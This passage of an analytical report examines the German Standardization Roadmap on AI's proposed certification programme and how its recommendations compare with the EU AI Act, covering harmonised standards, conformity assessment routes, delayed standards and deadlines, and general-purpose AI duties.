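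The case for a horizontal testing programme is less convincing for test results. A model's accuracy depends on the data it is used on, so accuracy measured on one hospital's X-rays may not hold at another hospital with different equipment. If each sector has to repeat the general tests under its own conditions, the programme will save less work than DIN and DKE hope. It would still be useful as a shared method, but it could hardly provide a certificate that is valid everywhere.

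### What became of the programme

ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), a German project on AI certification, began before the roadmap came out. It brings together Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for AI, with the BSI, DIN and several universities. DIN's *Certified AI* also lists about 25 associated partners, from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade. The project's first result was a guideline that takes developers and testers through analysing risks, setting measurable targets, choosing measures to reach them and arguing that the system has met them. Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* offers this guidance free of charge. Auditors can use the guideline, though one from a research institute has less authority than a standard.

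The roadmap called for the programme to be based on two international standards. TAISEC would contain the criteria for evaluating trustworthy AI, and TAISEM the method. The idea came from the BSI. *Evaluation Standards for Conformity Assessment of Trustworthy Cloud-based AI Applications* (Loevenich, 2022) presented the office's plan in May 2022. The plan named cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Huawei as partners and included use cases in health care, cars and finance. It was due to run until 2025 and end with a European or international standard.

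Neither TAISEC nor TAISEM appears to have been developed as a standard. DIN's progress report of December 2024 doesn't mention them, and no later project seems to use their names. Parts of them may have survived under other titles. According to DIN's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, the SC 42 working group that was due to receive the two proposals began a document on quality evaluation, ISO/IEC 25058, in July 2025. ISO/IEC 42007, which is guidance for people who develop assessment schemes for AI, is closer in purpose to recommendation 1. DIN's *Rahmenwerk und Leitlinien für die Entwicklung von Konformitätsbewertungssystemen für KI-Systeme* gives November 2024 as the start of work on it. DIN doesn't link either document to TAISEC or TAISEM.

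DIN attributes only two items to recommendation 1. The first, ISO/IEC 42006, was still a draft in December 2024. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, so it belongs to level 3 and concerns the assessment of organisations. It does little for the testing of AI systems, which takes up most of the roadmap's chapter. The second is the AICRIS project, which DIN names but does not describe.

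Other documents fill particular gaps. DIN Media, DIN's publishing house, lists DIN/TS 92004, a free pre-standard from July 2024 on identifying and analysing risks throughout an AI system's life. It covers the start of the risk procedure, but judging by its title, it may not explain how to derive requirements for each component. DIN SPEC 92006, which was unfinished in December 2024, addresses need 03-05 with requirements for AI test tools. These matter because a faulty tool could distort every test that relies on it.

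At European level, CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2025) refers to the same standards for assessors and accreditation bodies as the roadmap. It covers both general and industry-specific assessment, but DIN describes its focus as the assessment process and an analysis of gaps. Work on the report began in June 2022, so the roadmap can't have prompted it. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) covers test methods and went to a final vote between June and August 2025.

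This work had not produced a working certification system by 2025. Meyer-Vitali (2025) wrote in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* that many aspects still had to be defined before anyone could test AI carefully under the AI Act. Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger (2025) concluded in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* that no complete and practical route to certification existed.

Narrower schemes have since appeared. *MISSION KI* (2025), from VDE, one of DKE's two parent organisations, announced a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI and an online testing portal. The standard resembles the horizontal programme but leaves out high-risk systems, for which testing matters most. The BSI proposed general evaluation standards in 2022. It has since published a catalogue of test criteria for AI in a single sector, finance, as the consultancy d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI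 Systems in Finance* reports. DIN and DKE's fraud example comes from the same sector.

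## How does the roadmap fit the EU AI Act?

DIN and DKE analysed the draft AI Act that the European Commission published in April 2021, and they expected it to take effect in 2024 or 2025. The final text entered into force on 1 August 2024 with staggered deadlines, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The adopted Act kept the draft's main structure, so most of the roadmap's legal analysis still makes sense. But several deadlines and annex numbers have changed, and the Act has a chapter that the draft lacked.

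The draft sorted AI systems into four groups. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems could go on the market only if they met the technical requirements and passed a conformity assessment. Providers of chatbots had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, and anyone who used AI to make deepfakes had to disclose that the content was artificial. The draft placed no new duties on other systems. A system was high-risk if it belonged to a product, such as a medical device, that already needed outside assessment under EU product law, or if its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as hiring, law enforcement and biometrics.

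The highest fines, up to 30 million euros or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, were for breaking the bans or the rules on data. Providers therefore had good reason to want clear standards for data in particular.

### How a standard gains legal effect

The EU has long divided the work between lawmakers and standards bodies. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the "New Approach" has confined such laws to essential requirements. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail, and DIN and DKE describe how they come about:

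1. The Commission announces in its yearly work programme where it wants standards. It then drafts a request and consults standards organisations, other interested groups and experts.
2. A committee of member states votes on the request.
3. The European standards organisations accept it, and their technical committees write the standard. A consultant paid by the Commission assesses whether the text fulfils the request and reflects the law.
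4. The Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

A member state or the European Parliament can still object after the citation.

Only the citation gives the standard its legal effect. Adam Leon Smith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards organisations could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The Commission's decision is the safeguard against this.

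Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must govern its training data properly, but the Act doesn't specify how many checks are enough. If a cited standard lists the checks and the company carries them out, the law presumes that it has met the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, so an inspector who disagrees has to show what is wrong. The company may use its own method instead, but would then have to justify it, probably with more technical documentation.

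### The ten subjects of the Commission's request

In May 2022, seven months before the roadmap appeared, the Commission published a draft request to the European standards organisations. The table lists the request's ten subjects alongside the corresponding articles of the draft Act and the closest parts of the roadmap.

| Subject | Draft Act | Nearest part of the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | Need 03-03, on turning the risks of a whole system into requirements for its parts |
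| Data and data governance | Article 10 | Recommendation 2, on data |
| Record-keeping through logs | Article 12 | No recommendation names it |
| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 | Need 03-01, on explanation methods; recommendation 3, on human involvement |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Recommendation 3 |
| Accuracy | Article 15 | Recommendation 1, on testing and certification |
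| Robustness | Article 15 | Recommendations 1 and 5, the latter on mobility |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Recommendation 5 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Articles 17 and 61 | Recommendation 1, which also covers management systems |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Recommendation 1; need 03-05, on test tools |

Some of these matches are loose. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, while need 03-03 covers one difficult step in that process. Need 03-01 is about when an explanation of an AI decision is reliable, but a provider must also give users much simpler information, such as the system's purpose. Need 03-05 covers the tools that testers use, which a standard on conformity assessment could leave out.

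The roadmap was more detailed than the Commission's request and wider in scope. None of the request's ten subjects covers the environmental footprint of AI, which several pilot projects in recommendation 6 address.

### When a provider needs an outside assessor

DIN and DKE describe two assessment routes for high-risk systems. Under internal control, the provider examines its own system and then applies the CE marking, the sign that a product conforms to EU law. Under the other route, a notified body inspects the provider's quality management and technical documentation. The body gets access to the training and test data, and to the source code if necessary, and can ask for further tests before issuing a certificate.

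According to the roadmap's text and flow chart, a provider may use internal control if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If it hasn't done so, or can't because the standards don't exist, it needs a notified body. DIN and DKE present this as the rule for all the uses in Annex III.

That is too broad, because Article 43 of the draft made the route depend on standards only for biometric systems, the first of the eight areas in Annex III. For the other seven, it prescribed internal control, with or without standards. The adopted Act has the same rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also describes biometric systems as the only ones in Annex III that currently concern notified bodies.

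On DIN and DKE's reading, the company with the hiring software would need a notified body until the standards were available. Under the law, the company does its own assessment with or without the standards, though they still matter to it because following them gives a presumption of conformity.

The mistake also weakens the legal case for the roadmap's proposed certification programme. Recommendation 1 states that the Commission's draft requires such a programme, but the draft didn't require a certificate for most of Annex III. There is still a commercial case, since a voluntary certificate might help to persuade customers.

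For AI in regulated products, the existing product law determines the procedure. The amendment clarifies that a high-risk AI component doesn't automatically require a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it.

### What DIN and DKE thought of the draft

DIN and DKE supported the draft Act overall, and their criticisms were mostly practical. They liked its risk-based approach, which concentrates regulation on dangerous uses and leaves most AI alone. They also expected uniform rules to give companies legal certainty, and they called the Act's focus on European values a "special unique selling point".

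The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence describes the definition of AI in the Commission's proposed Act as too broad and imprecise. The Commission's list of AI techniques included statistical approaches and search methods, which many ordinary programs also use. The adopted Act drops the list and defines AI by whether a system infers from its input how to generate results. This definition is narrower in principle, but the boundary is still not sharp.

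DIN and DKE were also concerned about medical devices. A manufacturer of AI for X-rays would have to comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. If its usual notified body could not assess compliance with both, it might need a second one, and any inconsistency between the two laws would add to the work. They also feared that short transition periods would leave notified bodies too little time to build capacity.

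The 2026 amendment addresses much of this. Bodies that seek designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and go through a unified procedure. Bodies already notified under product law may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duties in the AI Act. The Act will largely stop applying directly to machinery, and the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules. This evidence doesn't show that the roadmap led to these changes, but DIN and DKE had correctly identified the problem three and a half years earlier.

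The 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in products. By then, the assessors will need their own designation under the AI Act, so a shortage of notified bodies is still possible.

### Should committees or the Commission write the details?

DIN and DKE objected most strongly to common specifications, the technical requirements that the Commission itself can set when suitable standards are missing. They wanted them only as the "last possible fallback option". They argued that common specifications might compete with European standards and leave companies with two sets of technical requirements. They also argued that the Commission's procedure is less inclusive and transparent than the work of a standards committee.

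Critics of standards committees dispute this claim. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract and says that industry experts draft the technical standards that make them more prescriptive. The people who write the standards therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. Committee work can take years, and a large company can more easily pay an employee to attend than a charity can. By DIN's count, companies with at least 500 employees supplied 30% of the roadmap's contributors, while foundations and non-profit organisations supplied 9%.

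The organisations that develop the harmonised standards have also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve their transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). DIN and DKE had described the same organisations as more transparent than the Commission.

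Another objection is that engineers aren't the right people to judge fundamental rights. Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. A committee can standardise how to measure the gap, but whether four percentage points is acceptable is a question about discrimination. If the committee wrote a threshold into a technical standard, it would settle that question without any debate in a parliament.

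In reply to concerns about participation, the standards bodies can reasonably point out that their committees are open to experts who apply through a national institute, and that decisions need consensus, so a majority can't simply outvote a minority. DIN and DKE also consider industry's expertise essential to writing requirements that companies can carry out. The Commission plans to reform the system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports proposals for faster work and more representation of smaller companies, though adding them would not by itself bring in trade unions or civil-rights groups.

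The consultant's assessment, the Commission's decision on citation and the right to object also limit what a committee can do. But the people making these checks compare the standard with the same abstract legal text, so they can catch a standard that ignores discrimination more easily than one that sets a debatable threshold. Committees are therefore better suited to deciding the format of a log file than the limits of fair treatment, and DIN and DKE's preference for standards is more convincing for some of the ten subjects than for others.

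The adopted Act partly addresses the objection about rights. It keeps common specifications as a fallback, as DIN and DKE wanted, but Article 41 allows them when standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights, as well as when standards organisations refuse a request or miss its deadline. In each case, the Commission must also expect no suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable time.

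### Late standards and later deadlines

DIN and DKE expected European standards on transparency, logging, fairness, risk assessment and privacy by autumn 2024, which was much too optimistic. They rightly warned of delays, because consensus takes time, and said the Act should not become mandatory until the standards were ready.

The Commission issued its formal request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* confirms that the request covered the proposal's technical areas. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, therefore had to start work on standards for a law whose wording could still change. After the Act was adopted, the Commission revised the request to fit the final text and to ask specifically for harmonised standards, as its *Standardisation request AI Act main document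 and annexes* explains.

The June 2025 revision extended the deadline only to August. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, although the Official Journal had not yet cited it. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

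As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the others requested by the Commission were still under development. EN 18286 helps providers with Article 17, which covers how they organise their work. The company with the hiring software could use the standard to plan its documentation and responsibilities, but the standard does not specify how accurate the software has to be. The roadmap called most strongly for test methods on the harder subjects, including accuracy and robustness.

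The European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for AI in products. Their stated reasons included late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Common specifications weren't available in time either.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies |
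| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

DIN and DKE had asked for transition periods long enough for the standards to be ready, and companies have now received more time. As a result, the people whom the high-risk rules are meant to protect, such as job applicants, will wait longer for those protections. Some older systems will remain exempt for even longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

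### What the adopted Act added

The draft regulated AI mainly by its use, which is hard when the same model can write a poem, sort job applications or summarise a medical file. During the negotiations, the Council and Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The chapter places duties on the providers of these models, however others later use them.

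Recommendation 2 of the roadmap mentions the large models GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, but only as examples of how much data training requires. The roadmap's analysis of the Act covers no duties for the models themselves, because the draft Act contained none. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the economics minister received the roadmap, too late to influence it. DIN has since tried to catch up, and by December 2024 it had user groups on foundation models (large general-purpose models) and on putting the AI Act into practice.

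European standards for these models have not progressed as far. Article 40 of the adopted Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow cited standards. The duties became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, but by October the Commission still hadn't requested any standards for these models, according to European Parliament Research. It refers companies to a code of practice instead. Providers can use the code to show how they comply, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

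The adopted Act also differs from the draft in smaller ways. A system covered by Annex III can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document that judgement. The Act also required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, which the 2026 amendment softened to a duty to support the development of that knowledge.

### German influence on the European standards

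Germany's clearest influence on the European work came before the second edition. The first edition contributed to the founding of JTC 21, and the committee had a German chair. A chair can shape the agenda and help settle disputes, but can't decide alone what a standard says, because the committee needs consensus.

The second edition was meant to have a more specific influence by feeding the standardization needs it identifies into European and international committees, according to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*. This shows intent, but it would take committee records or successive drafts to show that a German proposal changed a particular standard.

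The similarity between the roadmap and JTC 21's programme is much weaker evidence of the roadmap's influence. Risk management, data quality and human oversight appear in both, but they were already in the Commission's draft Act of 2021 and its draft request of May 2022. DIN and DKE used both documents when they wrote the roadmap, and JTC 21 works from the Commission's later request, so the two would have looked alike even if nobody in JTC 21 had read the roadmap.
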